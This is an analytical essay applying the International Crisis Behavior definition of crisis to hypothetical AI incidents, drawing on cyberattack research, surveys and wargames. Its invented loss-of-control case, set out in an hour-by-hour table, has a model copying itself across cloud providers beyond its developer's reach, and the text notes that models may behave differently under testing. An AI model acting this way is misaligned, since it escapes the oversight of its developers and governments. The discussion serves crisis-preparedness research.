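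That answer seems right, but it leaves out the period when leaders do not know what happened. Brecher thought uncertain leaders were likely to feel more time pressure, and an AI incident could leave them uncertain for days or weeks. Past crises offer little evidence about whether leaders would assume an accident or an attack in the meantime, and that assumption could determine whether they expect fighting.

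### A forecast that could turn out wrong

To forecast how governments will react to AI incidents, someone would have to state in advance which incidents the forecast covers, what reaction to expect and by when. The choice of incidents matters. Hermann (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, compared a framework for government decisions with historical cases, chosen partly because scholars already knew some of them well, and did not claim that the cases were representative. For AI incidents, a forecaster should fix the rule for including cases before anyone knows how governments reacted.

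For example, the forecast could cover every AI incident in the next five years that kills at least ten people or cuts off power, water or hospital care for at least a million people for a day. It could then make two predictions about the month after each incident:

- If the affected government has not blamed a foreign state, its leaders will threaten force or put their military on alert against another state in fewer than one case in twenty.
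- If the government has blamed a state with which it is in a protracted conflict, its leaders will do so in at least one case in three.

The numbers are only illustrations, since no one yet has the data to choose them well. Threats and alerts are also imperfect signs of what leaders expect, because a government may hide its fears or bluff. But outsiders can observe them without waiting decades for the archives to open. Observers would also need to record the order of events, so that an alert issued before the government blamed anyone would count under the first prediction.

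If five of twenty incidents without blame led to threats or alerts, that would be strong evidence against the first prediction. With a true rate of one in twenty, the chance of seeing five or more would be less than three in a thousand. The second prediction would look doubtful if governments repeatedly blamed a long-standing rival and then responded only with arrests, sanctions or protests.

Another useful test would compare these predictions with predictions based only on the number of deaths. If the death toll predicted threats and alerts just as well, knowing whom leaders blamed would add nothing to the forecast, and the case for using expected hostilities to predict reactions to AI incidents would be much weaker.

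## Threat to basic values and finite time: the two conditions an AI incident meets more easily

Leaders can believe that their state's basic values are under threat, or that they have limited time to act, without facing an enemy. A serious AI incident could therefore produce the first two perceptions in Brecher's definition more readily than the third. It may not produce both, however. A government may regard the incident as a company's problem, or learn of it only after the time to respond has passed.

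### The scale of threatened values

Brecher and Wilkenfeld rank the things that a crisis can threaten, and their 2003 codebook for crisis actors gives an example for every rank.

| Code | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Economic | Egypt, 1992: Sudan let a Canadian company look for oil in Halaib, a border area that both countries claimed |
| 1 | Limited military | Uganda, 1976: Israel's raid on Entebbe airport |
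| 2 | Political, such as the overthrow of the government or subversion | Nicaragua, Panama, Haiti and the Dominican Republic, 1959: invasions by exiles with Cuban help |
| 3 | Territorial, such as annexation or separatism | China, 1931: Japanese military operations after the Mukden incident |
| 4 | To influence, such as declining power or diplomatic isolation | The United States and the Soviet Union, 1956: Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal |
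| 5 | Of grave damage, meaning large casualties in war or mass bombing | Taiwan, 1958: the build-up of Chinese forces near Quemoy and Matsu |
| 6 | To existence, such as genocide, occupation or total annexation | Ethiopia, 1934–36: Italy's invasion |

There is also a code 7 for "other" threats, which has no example and presumably no rank.

Even a threat of the lowest rank satisfies the first condition. Egypt's leaders were in a foreign policy crisis over an oil licence, so an AI incident would not have to endanger the survival of the state. A large economic loss would be enough if leaders saw it as a threat to basic values.

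The scale is harder to use when many people die without an attack, because its definition of grave damage refers only to war. Suppose a faulty AI system at a chemical plant released a gas that killed 20,000 people. A coder who kept to the wording could not enter "grave damage". "Economic" would be clearly wrong, and "threat to existence", which includes the survival of the population, would overstate what happened, so the coder would have to enter "other". The leaders would certainly perceive a threat to basic values, but the dataset would have no good way to record how grave it was.

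### Core values and high-priority values

In his work on Israel, Brecher divided basic values into two kinds. Core values, such as the survival of the population, sovereignty and territorial integrity, stay much the same from one government to the next. High-priority values come from the material or ideological interests of the leaders in office, so an election can change them.

Including the second kind makes "basic values" a looser phrase than it looks, closer to the "high-priority goals" in Hermann's definition. Hermann later loosened his own wording too, and by 1980 he was writing of "valued goals", according to a note in *Crises in World Politics*.

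The distinction matters for AI because almost any government would react to a danger to a core value, but reactions to other dangers will vary. A government that has built its economic plan around a national AI company may see an attack on that company as an attack on the country, while its successor, or a neighbouring government with no such company, may see the same attack as an ordinary crime.

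### Four invented incidents on the scale

The places given to these four incidents are inferences from the codebook's wording.

In the first case, the three-day January blackout, factories stop, food spoils and some people die of cold. Leaders would see a threat to the economy, which ranks lowest on the scale, and a threat to lives, for which the scale has no peacetime category. Few governments would think the survival of the population was at stake. But ministers answer to voters for heat and light, so they would very likely regard three days without either as at least a high priority.

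The second incident is misuse. Two men in a rented laboratory ask a commercial AI model for help growing a dangerous virus, and it solves problems that had held them up for a year. Police arrest them but cannot account for several vials. If scientific advisers tell the head of government that the virus could kill a large part of the population, the threat is to existence, which ranks highest and is a core value in Brecher's sense. If they expect a few hundred deaths, the incident probably belongs under "other", like the gas leak. The rank therefore depends on an early scientific estimate, which may be wrong.

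In the third incident, thieves copy the weights of a leading company's unreleased model. Weights are the numbers a company obtains by training a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model without the company's permission. Nobody is hurt, but if leaders believe that a rival state now has the model, they may fear a decline in their country's power. That is a threat to influence, which ranks above a territorial threat on this scale. If the victim were a superpower, coders would probably add an adverse change in the global balance of power, as they did for the Berlin blockade.

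The fourth is a malfunction in which a model that its developer is still testing copies itself to a cloud company's computers, and the developer cannot shut the copies down. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call this kind of event a loss of control, which they define as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

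This incident is the hardest to rank because the copies may do no visible harm at first, so leaders would have to judge the threat by what the copies might do. From the same evidence, one adviser might describe a large bill for stolen computing time and another the end of human control over the economy. Leaders could therefore rank the incident anywhere from an economic threat to a threat to existence.

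### A national value or a company's problem

In three of the four incidents, a private company is likely to know first, and it may own the system that failed. Its executives will probably call engineers and lawyers before a minister. Government leaders who hear that a firm has lost some files may reasonably leave the matter to the firm and the police.

Governments have treated losses to companies as national threats before. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, it took the Suez Canal Company's property, but British and French leaders saw far more at stake than the shareholders' money. The Halaib case also involved a company's business, but Egypt was worried because Sudan had granted the licence on land that Egypt claimed. In both cases, though, a foreign government had acted openly, so leaders could easily see that the dispute was between states.

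Coders record the main issue of each crisis as leaders first perceived it, so the stolen weights could count as either an economic or a military-security issue. The codebook lists "treatment of property" under economic issues and "change in the military balance" under military-security ones. If leaders speak of both, coders enter the military-security issue, because they must choose the category nearest the top of the list. Another variable records a later change of issue, which would suit a theft that ministers first treated as a commercial matter and then as a military one.

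Harm outside the company would probably matter most. A blackout reaches every household, so ministers cannot leave it to the grid operator. They have much less reason to step in when an escaped model has so far harmed only its developer. They might also wait because no ministry is responsible. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use almost the same case, an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They suggest that governments ask who would detect the model today, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it. If a government has no answer, the company is left to handle the problem.

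The rank of the people handling an incident is a poor guide to what leaders think of it. Brecher and Wilkenfeld record the highest-ranking person mainly responsible for a state's communications in a crisis. In the 1963–64 crisis between Dahomey (now Benin) and Niger, government officials did most of the communicating. So even if a civil servant handles the calls with an AI company and foreign governments, the head of government may perceive a threat to basic values.

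### A deadline that leaders believe in

The second condition, finite time to respond, also concerns what leaders believe. On 10 April 1973, Israel put its forces on full alert, expecting an Egyptian attack. No attack came that spring, and the crisis had subsided by late June. Brecher and Wilkenfeld include it in their data as the Israel Mobilization Crisis because Israeli leaders thought they had to be ready before any attack.

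Unlike Hermann's "short time", Brecher's "finite time" does not require a close deadline. Maoz (1982), in *Crisis initiation*, called the precise meaning of short or finite time highly ambiguous but still thought a definition needed the condition. He added that 827 serious disputes between states since 1815 had lasted about 99 days on average, and that such disputes largely overlap with crises. This average measures how long disputes lasted, which may differ from how long leaders thought they had, but it suggests that a deadline several weeks away would not be unusual.

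In the archive description of their data, Brecher and Wilkenfeld worded the second condition more strictly, as finite time to respond to "the external threat to basic values". Under a literal reading, a case in which ministers hurried to restore heat after a fault in their own country's software would fail the second condition as well as the third, because the threat came from inside the country. The codebook's entry on triggers, however, mentions only "time pressure for response" and accepts internal causes. The looser reading is probably better, but a strict coder could exclude a domestic malfunction without asking whether anyone expected fighting.

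ICB coders count response times in whole days, so a government that responded 20 minutes after learning of a threat and one that took until the evening would both get a 1. This is precise enough for most of the last century's crises. But it cannot show whether leaders behave differently when they have minutes instead of hours, which planners for AI incidents would want to know.

### When the event is over before leaders hear of it

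Suppose that at 3.10 one morning, automated trading agents drive a country's currency down by a fifth in four minutes. The exchanges halt trading, and the central bank wakes the finance minister at four o'clock, three-quarters of an hour after the event has ended.

However fast the crash was, the finite-time condition is met if the minister and the head of government believe they still have to do something by a certain time. If markets reopen at eight and the same agents are still connected, the government has four hours to prevent a second crash, so the condition holds from four rather than from ten past three. If the central bank has already found the fault, disconnected the agents and reversed the trades, the government has no deadline and the condition fails.

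The grid failure meets the finite-time condition more easily. The AI system may disconnect half the country in seconds, but the cold lasts for three days, so leaders face a deadline as soon as they understand how long repairs will take.

Some past triggers were also over quickly. Israeli commandos spent about an hour and a half at Entebbe before flying out with most of the hostages, but the dataset still lists Uganda as facing a limited military threat. After the aircraft had gone, its leaders could still fear another raid or consider retaliation.

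Someone could object that a possible second crash is a different threat, and that the first produced no crisis because nobody in government had time to respond to it. The ICB data include at least one case in which leaders had very little time. On 14 March 1939, Hitler informed Czechoslovakia's President Hácha that German troops had taken Moravská Ostrava and stood ready all around Bohemia and Moravia. Czechoslovakia surrendered, and the codebook uses this as its example of a government that made no response. But Hácha still had hours to decide, unlike the finance minister, who had no time. The objection therefore seems right if the incident is truly over, but weak if the faulty software is still running.

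Fast incidents also raise a problem the codebook was not designed to handle. Its variables are defined for cases in which leaders perceive a trigger and then decide on a response. If a government lets automated defences disconnect foreign networks on their own, the main response could come hours before any leader knows of the threat, which would make the time between perception and response negative.

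### When nobody finds out for months

Suppose thieves copy the model's weights in February and the company discovers the theft in October. The leaders' time to respond starts in October at the earliest. Brecher and Wilkenfeld date the American crisis over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, to 16 September 1970, when intelligence reports revealed the construction, even though it must have begun earlier.

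The two cases differ in what leaders could still achieve. The base was still under construction in September 1970, so the United States had time to object before submarines could use it. By October the thieves have had a working copy of the model for eight months, and no government can make them forget what they have learned from it. One could therefore argue that the deadline passed in February, and that leaders who learn of the theft in October perceive a loss with no time limit.

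That argument holds if leaders accept it, but they may see a new deadline in what the thieves could do next. If the model is good at finding software flaws, ministers may want banks and power companies to fix their systems before an attack. If they think a rival will use the model to build a better one within a year, they may want to act before then. In either case, the finite-time condition is met late, but fully. It fails only if leaders conclude that nothing they do by any date would make a difference. They would then perceive a threat without a deadline, much as Brecher's leaders do in the pre-crisis period.

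Late discovery does not necessarily make an incident feel less urgent. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. If someone had released the virus from the missing vials and it spread in the same way, ministers might not hear of it until hospitals began to fill. They would be weeks late and would probably feel more time pressure than in any of the other incidents.

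If the company knew of the theft in March and kept quiet, and a junior official received an email about it in June, a coder would still need to establish when the political leaders learned of it. The leaders would have good reason to give a late date after such a scandal.

### When there is no deadline at all

Some harm builds up gradually. For example, an AI system that helps doctors choose treatments might recommend one heart drug slightly too often, causing 300 extra deaths a year, spread over every region, that statisticians notice after three years. The error threatens lives, and a health minister would surely want to stop it. But there is no date after which it would be too late to correct the system, so the second condition, finite time, is not met.

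British planners seem to make a similar distinction. Mengesha and colleagues report that the country's risk register treats AI as a chronic driver of risk rather than an acute risk. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues criticise this approach because it excludes the unexpected emergencies that advanced AI could cause. For their own scenarios, they preferred events with clear triggers or tangible harm where possible, because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins.

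Brecher's finite-time condition applies when the chance to act will run out. The best argument for also applying it when harm grows with time is that delay kills people. At 300 deaths a year, 25 people die in every month of hesitation, and it sounds callous to say that the minister has all the time in the world. But correcting the system in June would work as well as correcting it in May, even though more people would have died by then. If the condition covered this kind of harm, it would also cover road deaths and air pollution.

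A slow harm could acquire a deadline. Leaders might learn that the last doctors who can work without the system will have retired by 2031, after which the country could no longer switch it off safely. Their time to respond would then be finite, though long. No version of the definition states how distant a deadline may be, and two coders could reasonably disagree about whether five years is short enough. A more ordinary deadline might come from a newspaper's plan to publish the figures on Sunday, although the threat may then be mainly to the minister's career rather than to basic values.

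### How a warning would reach the head of government

Leaders can perceive the threat and the time limit only if somebody tells them about the incident. Somani and colleagues found weaknesses at each stage of that process for a loss of control. Detection relies mainly on the developer, which tests a model before release and monitors it afterwards. Independent evaluators check little of this work, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. If a developer has published a model's weights, other people can modify and run it with little monitoring.

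Once engineers suspect a problem, they have to decide whether to raise the alarm. When the RAND report came out in July 2025, companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, an executive has to make a judgement call, and can easily justify waiting a few more hours for better information. A false alarm would be embarrassing and expensive, and the engineers might still solve the problem quietly.

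Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear escalation protocols and practise them. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources. Mengesha and colleagues list mandatory reporting of serious incidents among the steps governments have since taken. But they also found that developers' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ considerably, and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

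Better reporting would, somewhat oddly, make an AI incident more likely to meet the ICB's finite-time condition. Leaders who hear of an incident early are more likely to find that they can still act, and so to perceive a deadline. The same escape could meet the first two conditions for a well-informed government but not for one that learned of it too late to respond.

Leaders also need advisers who can estimate how much time remains. Mengesha and colleagues rated how useful various government capabilities would be in hypothetical AI emergencies and whether governments could use them in time. They found that existing institutions could supply some of what was needed for biological and cyber threats, but judged governments less ready for a loss of control. In one loss-of-control scenario, they rated 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable. These are early results from a small team that rated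 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The difference is still plausible, because health agencies have long experience of estimating how fast a disease spreads and no agency has comparable experience with escaped software.

Brecher's wording allows for this kind of uncertainty because it requires leaders to be aware that time is finite, not to know when it will run out.

### One escape, hour by hour

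The following timeline expands on the fourth incident, in which a model escapes. The times are invented, and a real case could run much faster or slower. Hour 0 is 10 p.m. on a Friday.

| Hour | What happens | What political leaders could perceive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model copies itself to a cloud company's computers | Nothing |
| 9 | Monitoring software flags a large data transfer, and the engineer on duty takes it for a misdirected backup | Nothing |
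| 21 | The developer's security team finds the copies running and suspects a human thief | Nothing |
| 27 | The cloud company closes the account, but the copies have already spread to two other providers | Nothing |
| 36 | The developer calls the national cybersecurity agency, where officials open a case of theft | Nothing, because only officials know |
| 46 | The agency finds copies inside hospital and port networks and briefs the head of government | A threat to basic values |
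| 50 | Engineers estimate that in two more days they will no longer be able to find every copy | Finite time to respond |
| 61 | Investigators trace some copies to a data centre in a rival state, whose government does not answer calls | Possibly a heightened probability of military hostilities |

The engineers' deadline falls at hour 98, but the leaders do not learn that it exists until more than half of the time between the escape and the deadline has passed. The copies were easiest to stop even earlier, when they were all at one cloud company and no political leader knew about them. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

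The entry at hour 46 depends on the hospitals and the port. If the agency had found the copies only on rented machines, the head of government might have received a short note on Monday morning about a security problem at a technology company. The entry at hour 50 depends on an estimate that a more cautious engineer might have declined to give. At hour 61, leaders would have to believe that the rival government was protecting or directing the copies, and that the dispute could lead to force. They would probably stop believing this if that government rang back at hour 62 and offered to switch the machines off.

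## Expected military hostilities: why most AI incidents fail the third condition

In the invented escape, leaders might have begun to expect fighting once investigators traced some copies to a rival state. But investigators would probably trace most AI incidents to a company's own mistake, and leaders would not expect fighting because they would have no opponent.

### What leaders have to expect

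The condition is met only if leaders think their own state is more likely than usual to become involved in military hostilities. A war between two other countries does not count unless leaders expect it to spread to their own. On its website, the International Crisis Behavior Project describes leaders facing a greater likelihood that hostilities "will engulf them".

The third condition also covers fighting that leaders might start themselves. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's view that leaders in a crisis think anything they do to counter the threat, short of giving in, raises a significant prospect of war. Ministers who are seriously considering an air strike on a foreign data centre therefore meet the condition even if nobody has threatened them.

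The wording does not require the opponent to be a state. In their archive description, Brecher and Wilkenfeld mention "adversaries" when they define an international crisis, but not when they define a foreign policy crisis.

"More likely than usual" is harder to pin down. Suppose the same AI-caused blackout hits two countries. In one, which has friendly neighbours, leaders raise their estimate of the chance of fighting in the next month from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In the other, which borders an old enemy, they raise it from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. The first estimate grows tenfold and the second only doubles, but the second increase is about 22 times as large in absolute terms. The second country is the better candidate for meeting the condition, because the condition concerns what leaders perceive, and few would notice a change from one tiny risk to another.

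Iakhnis and James argue that only the expectation of military hostilities can be missing when the other two conditions are present, because leaders who expect fighting must already perceive a threat and a time limit. But a government that plans to conquer a weak neighbour may expect fighting without feeling threatened. The argument still fits AI incidents, where the harm comes first and any suspicion of an enemy comes later.

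### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that most AI incidents fail the condition is an inference from its wording, and runs as follows:

1. Leaders who expect hostilities must have an opponent in mind.
2. A malfunction has no opponent, and the developer is usually a private company, often at home or in an allied country.
3. The responses that would help are technical, legal or diplomatic.
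4. Leaders therefore have no reason to expect fighting.

A real blackout supports this argument. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A software bug had silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, so the operators did not realise that their lines were failing. This was less than two years after the attacks of September 2001, and many people first suspected terrorism. President Bush said the same evening that it was not a terrorist act. Officials in each country suggested that the trouble had started in the other, and the two governments then set up a joint task force to find the cause. The software was not AI, but the event otherwise closely resembles the hypothetical January blackout. Leaders faced a threat and a deadline, and even blamed a neighbour, but they did not expect to fight it.

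Past crises support this. *Back to the Brink* (Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten, 2016), a study for a Dutch research institute, reports that direct violent acts, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, triggered 41 per cent of the crises in the ICB data for 1918 to 2007. It adds that accidents sometimes trigger crises, but usually where states already have conflicting interests. Unrest over a World Cup qualifying match set off the 1969 "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras, which had long disagreed over land reform and migrant workers. A software fault could presumably do the same between two states already close to fighting.

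### Opponents that are not states

States often fight groups rather than other states. In April 1965, rebels in the Dominican Republic tried to restore Juan Bosch, the elected president whom the army had overthrown. President Johnson feared a second Cuba and sent more than 20,000 troops. A note in *Crises in World Politics* lists this as a case with a single crisis actor, the United States. American leaders expected to fight one side in another country's civil war.

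Such cases are common enough that the International Crisis Behavior Project publishes separate data on non-state actors for crises from 1987 onward. It describes these actors as crucial to how leaders perceived many crises.

A group that misused AI could therefore be an opponent, but whether leaders expected military hostilities would depend largely on where the group was. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The Japanese government treated this as a crime, because its own police could raid the cult's buildings. In 2001, al-Qaeda's leaders were in Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers refused to hand them over, and the United States went to war. If the two men who grew a virus with an AI model's help had worked in a camp that no police force could reach, rather than in a rented laboratory,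 leaders might well have discussed an air strike.

An escaped AI system would not meet the third condition merely because leaders regard it as an opponent. If the copies run on computers inside the country, shutting them down is not a military hostility in the ICB sense, even if soldiers have to blow up the building. If the computers are abroad and the government there refuses to switch them off, an attack on them would be an attack on that country, and leaders would expect to fight its government rather than the software.

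### When leaders blame a government for its company

A malfunction has no opponent at the moment it happens, but leaders may later decide that the developer's government is responsible.

International law makes this fairly difficult. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is not normally responsible for what private people or companies do. It becomes responsible if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice applied this last principle in 1980, after militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran. It held that Iran's government had made the occupation its own act by endorsing it.

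A government can also be at fault for doing nothing. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. By analogy, a government might be responsible if it knew that a company's system was damaging hospitals abroad and let it continue, even if the government had not built the system or ordered the damage.

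However, a government can hold another legally responsible without expecting war. Britain took Albania to court, and Iakhnis and James list the case as a near crisis, in which leaders do not expect hostilities. They also list the Toshiba Propeller Incident of 1986 to 1988, which is closer to an AI case because it began with a private company in an allied country. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, had broken export controls by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled tools for making quieter submarine propellers. American leaders believed the sale had damaged their security and thought Japan had been lax. Japan tightened its export controls, and Congress imposed sanctions on the company.

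Alliances make fighting even less likely. Sweijs and colleagues say that disputes within the European Union, however bitter, are not crises, because nobody expects one member to attack another. If a French company's AI system shut down German ports, German ministers might be furious with Paris, but the incident would not meet the hostility condition. Alliances do not completely rule out such crises, and the ICB data include the "Cod War" between Britain and Iceland, both NATO members. But that dispute involved armed or government ships confronting each other at sea, which a faulty program does not bring about.

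The claim that the developer is often at home or in an allied country also holds for some states more than others. Many leading AI developers are American or Chinese. An American company's mistake would be an ally's mistake for Japan or the Netherlands but an enemy's for Iran, whose leaders would have little reason to believe the company when it said it had acted alone. American officials would have the same doubts if a Chinese system failed inside an American port, especially if its developer also worked for the Chinese military.

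Leaders have sometimes ignored the distinction between a private group and its government. When Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in July 2006, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, called the raid an act of war by Lebanon. The Lebanese government, in which Hezbollah had ministers, replied that it had not known of the raid in advance. Israel bombed Beirut's airport anyway. Hezbollah had used violence deliberately, and Israel and Lebanon had a long history of fighting, so the case offers little reason to expect a war over a software fault. But it does show that leaders can blame another state's government for a private group's actions if they think the government should have controlled the group.

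### Useful responses and precautionary alerts

Technical, legal and diplomatic responses usually work best, since soldiers cannot, for example, repair grid software. Sweijs and colleagues add that deterrence can prevent deliberate escalation but does little against accidents, for which they recommend better operational control and hotlines between governments.

One exception would be an escaped model whose copies were all in one foreign data centre, because destroying the building would stop it. Destroying it would rarely be practical, because the copies could spread to other providers, as they did in the hypothetical escape. Leaders would also have to rule out asking someone to cut the power, which would be much easier.

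A harder problem for the argument is that leaders can expect fighting even when they think force would be useless to them. A blackout might disable radar stations along a disputed border. Ministers could know that their own software caused it and still fear that the neighbour would take advantage. If they put forces on alert because they believed an attack had become more likely, they would meet the hostility condition without blaming anyone else for the blackout.

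A government can raise its military alert without such a belief. It may be following a standing plan, or it may judge that an unnecessary alert would do less harm than failing to prepare for a real threat. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces worldwide on higher alert before it knew who was behind the attacks. Vladimir Putin quickly let the White House know that Russia would not respond with an alert of its own. American leaders expected further violence that day, but not from Russia. After an AI incident, researchers would need to find out whom ministers had feared before treating an alert as evidence of a crisis.

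The last step of the argument has another weakness. Leaders may expect fighting without good reason, for example because they mistake a malfunction for an attack. Brecher's definition depends on perceptions, so that mistake would be enough to meet the third condition. The argument therefore supports a prediction only about most incidents, in which leaders learn fairly soon that a company's system has failed and have no dangerous neighbour waiting to exploit the failure.

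### What cyberattacks have led to

The closest evidence comes from cyberattacks. They can cause the same kinds of damage as AI incidents, and it often takes time to discover who was responsible. Unlike malfunctions, most cyberattacks involve someone who meant to do harm. If even cyberattacks seldom make leaders expect fighting, malfunctions should do so even less often.

Event data support the first half of that reasoning. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 20 of 126 pairs had used cyber operations against each other, and that most of these operations were limited. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reviewed later case studies, experiments and wargames and concluded that they had found little or no evidence that cyber operations increase violence within crises.

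Even very costly cyberattacks have not led governments to use force. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine, stopped the shipping company Maersk from booking cargo and caused about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until the following February. They responded with statements, sanctions and, later, criminal charges.

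Some evidence points the other way. *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, a doctoral thesis, found that states that lose digital information through cyberattacks may respond with a low-level threat or military action. It also suggests that rivals avoid serious cyberattacks on each other because they fear escalation. If so, cyberattacks have rarely led to military hostilities partly because attackers choose ones they think the victim will tolerate. Nobody limits an AI malfunction in this way, so the record of cyberattacks may be a poor guide to how governments would react if software accidentally killed thousands of people.

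### Surveys: how people respond to an attack

Experiments partly solve this problem, because researchers can decide how severe the attack is. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das report a survey experiment in which American respondents read about cyberattacks that differed in their effects and in how sure officials were about who had carried them out. Respondents were much more willing to support air strikes when an attack caused deaths than when it caused economic losses. Agreement between the two political parties about who was responsible also increased support for retaliation, though by less.

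The effect of deaths could weaken the argument about AI, because a malfunction can kill people and deaths may create public pressure for a military response. But the respondents were judging incidents that had a culprit. Nobody asked them whether they wanted air strikes after a fatal software error, when there would be no obvious target.

People's willingness to escalate seems to depend on the type of weapon as well as the damage. Fischerkeller describes a 2019 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in which respondents considered a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant. They were far more reluctant to escalate over the cyberattack. People appear to put harm done through computers in a separate category, and they might be similarly reluctant to escalate over AI malfunctions.

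*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes another experiment, in which 800 people recruited online chose how a state should respond in a dispute. They chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time. This preference for restraint was not overwhelming, and it seemed to depend on the other state's political system. People might therefore forgive a democracy's faulty AI system more readily than a dictatorship's.

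These respondents were all members of the public. Leaders have more information and more to lose from starting a war, so the surveys are better evidence of the public pressure leaders would face than of what leaders would expect.

### Wargames: what experts expect an opponent to do

In wargames, players act as decision-makers in an invented conflict. From 2011 to 2016, the US Naval War College ran a series of them with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power. In five of the six games Schneider analysed, players launched cyberattacks only after they had begun conventional attacks. According to Fischerkeller, players repeatedly explained that they considered cyberattacks highly escalatory, and some feared that one could lead to nuclear war.

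Both this result and the survey findings can be true, despite the apparent contradiction, if people overestimate how strongly the other side will respond. The players feared a severe response when guessing how an opponent would react to their own attack, while most survey respondents were fairly restrained when deciding how to react to one.

Some leaders may have expected a cyberattack to lead to fighting that never came, so a long record of cyberattacks without wars does not prove that leaders saw little risk of hostilities at the time. Hardly any of the research on these attacks measures leaders' estimates of that risk, which a coder would need to apply Brecher's third condition.

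Schneider and colleagues later ran a larger game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team faced one milder and one more intense crisis between two states with similar nuclear forces. The researchers varied only whether the team's nuclear command system had a cyber weakness and whether the team had a way to break into its opponent's. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with a way into the opponent's system behaved most dangerously. They became overconfident, put nuclear forces on alert and planned attacks on the opponent's nuclear weapons. Some vulnerable teams also handed launch decisions to lower-ranking officers or to automated systems, which made an accidental launch more likely.

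If these results carry over to AI, leaders who were unsure whether they could trust their own systems would not necessarily resort to force. The greater danger would be a government that thought it had found a flaw in its rival's AI and wanted to exploit it while it still could. But the game cannot show whether a technical failure would start a crisis in peacetime, because the players were already in a crisis with a known enemy when they learned of the cyber weakness.

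Fischerkeller thinks this difference between peacetime and crisis is decisive. He accepts that cyber operations have not yet turned everyday competition into a military crisis by mistake, but he sees no reason to assume they would be as harmless once a crisis had begun. In a crisis, leaders are short of time and suspect that the opponent wants an immediate advantage, so they are more likely to find an accident suspicious. In May 2019, Israel bombed a Gaza building that it said Hamas hackers were using, which fits his view because the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend.

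### How far AI incidents resemble cyberattacks

When a state uses AI agents to break into another country's networks, the incident is a cyberattack, and the research applies almost directly. The agents may work faster or spread further than their users intended, but cyberattacks can also spread out of control without AI, as NotPetya did. Fischerkeller lists three reasons why the effects of ordinary cyberattacks are hard to predict: the target is complex, its network connects to others, and physical damage can set off further failures.

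Attribution is slow in both cases. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, adds that governments keep their cyber tools secret because the tools often lose their value once an opponent knows about them. A government that suspects a rival may therefore keep its evidence to itself. After a malfunction, the developer may instead have an incentive to publish records that show the fault, since these can clear its government of suspicion, although its lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

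Uncertainty about who is responsible does not always prevent a crisis. Murauskaite (2024) studied 360 foreign policy crises from 1963 to 2015, looking in part at the "gray zone", where states act ambiguously to avoid blame, typically by using a proxy such as a militia. Leaders in those cases expected hostilities even though some of their opponents had acted through proxies. But those leaders had someone to suspect, whereas with an AI malfunction it is also uncertain whether there is an opponent at all.

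AI incidents may differ from cyberattacks most in their physical effects. War on the Rocks notes that cyber operations generally destroy less than conventional attacks, which makes them easier to absorb. An AI-assisted virus could kill far more people than any cyberattack has. For that kind of misuse, the reassuring evidence on cyberattacks is nearly irrelevant, and the reaction to al-Qaeda in 2001 is probably a better comparison.

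Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) argue that whether a state responds to a crisis trigger with violence should depend partly on whether the trigger itself was violent. If an AI system crashed a train, leaders would have to decide whether the crash was a violent act, probably by asking whether someone had intended it.

### Should the condition stay in the definition?

The hostility condition may be flawed if it excludes a gas leak that kills 20,000 people but includes a dispute over fishing.

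Critics can point out that other definitions are broader. The US Defense Department uses "crisis" for a condition so important to national security that the president or the secretary of defense may consider committing military forces and resources, which could include sending army engineers to a domestic disaster. The ICB project's new volume from the University of Michigan Press also moves closer to the edges of the project's original subject, with chapters on forced migration, gray-zone crises and near crises. A critic could see this as a sign that ICB researchers now think the original scope was too narrow.

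Sweijs and colleagues think the definition is too broad. They would exclude crises that occur during a war, because it makes little sense to talk about a heightened probability of hostilities between states that are already fighting. The failure of a country's air defences in wartime, for example, could not be a crisis. They would also exclude sudden attacks that lead straight to war, since these leave no time for crisis management. They also worry that Western governments lost much of their skill at handling interstate crises after the Cold War, when they turned to terrorism and failed states, and that a definition covering every kind of emergency might make this worse.

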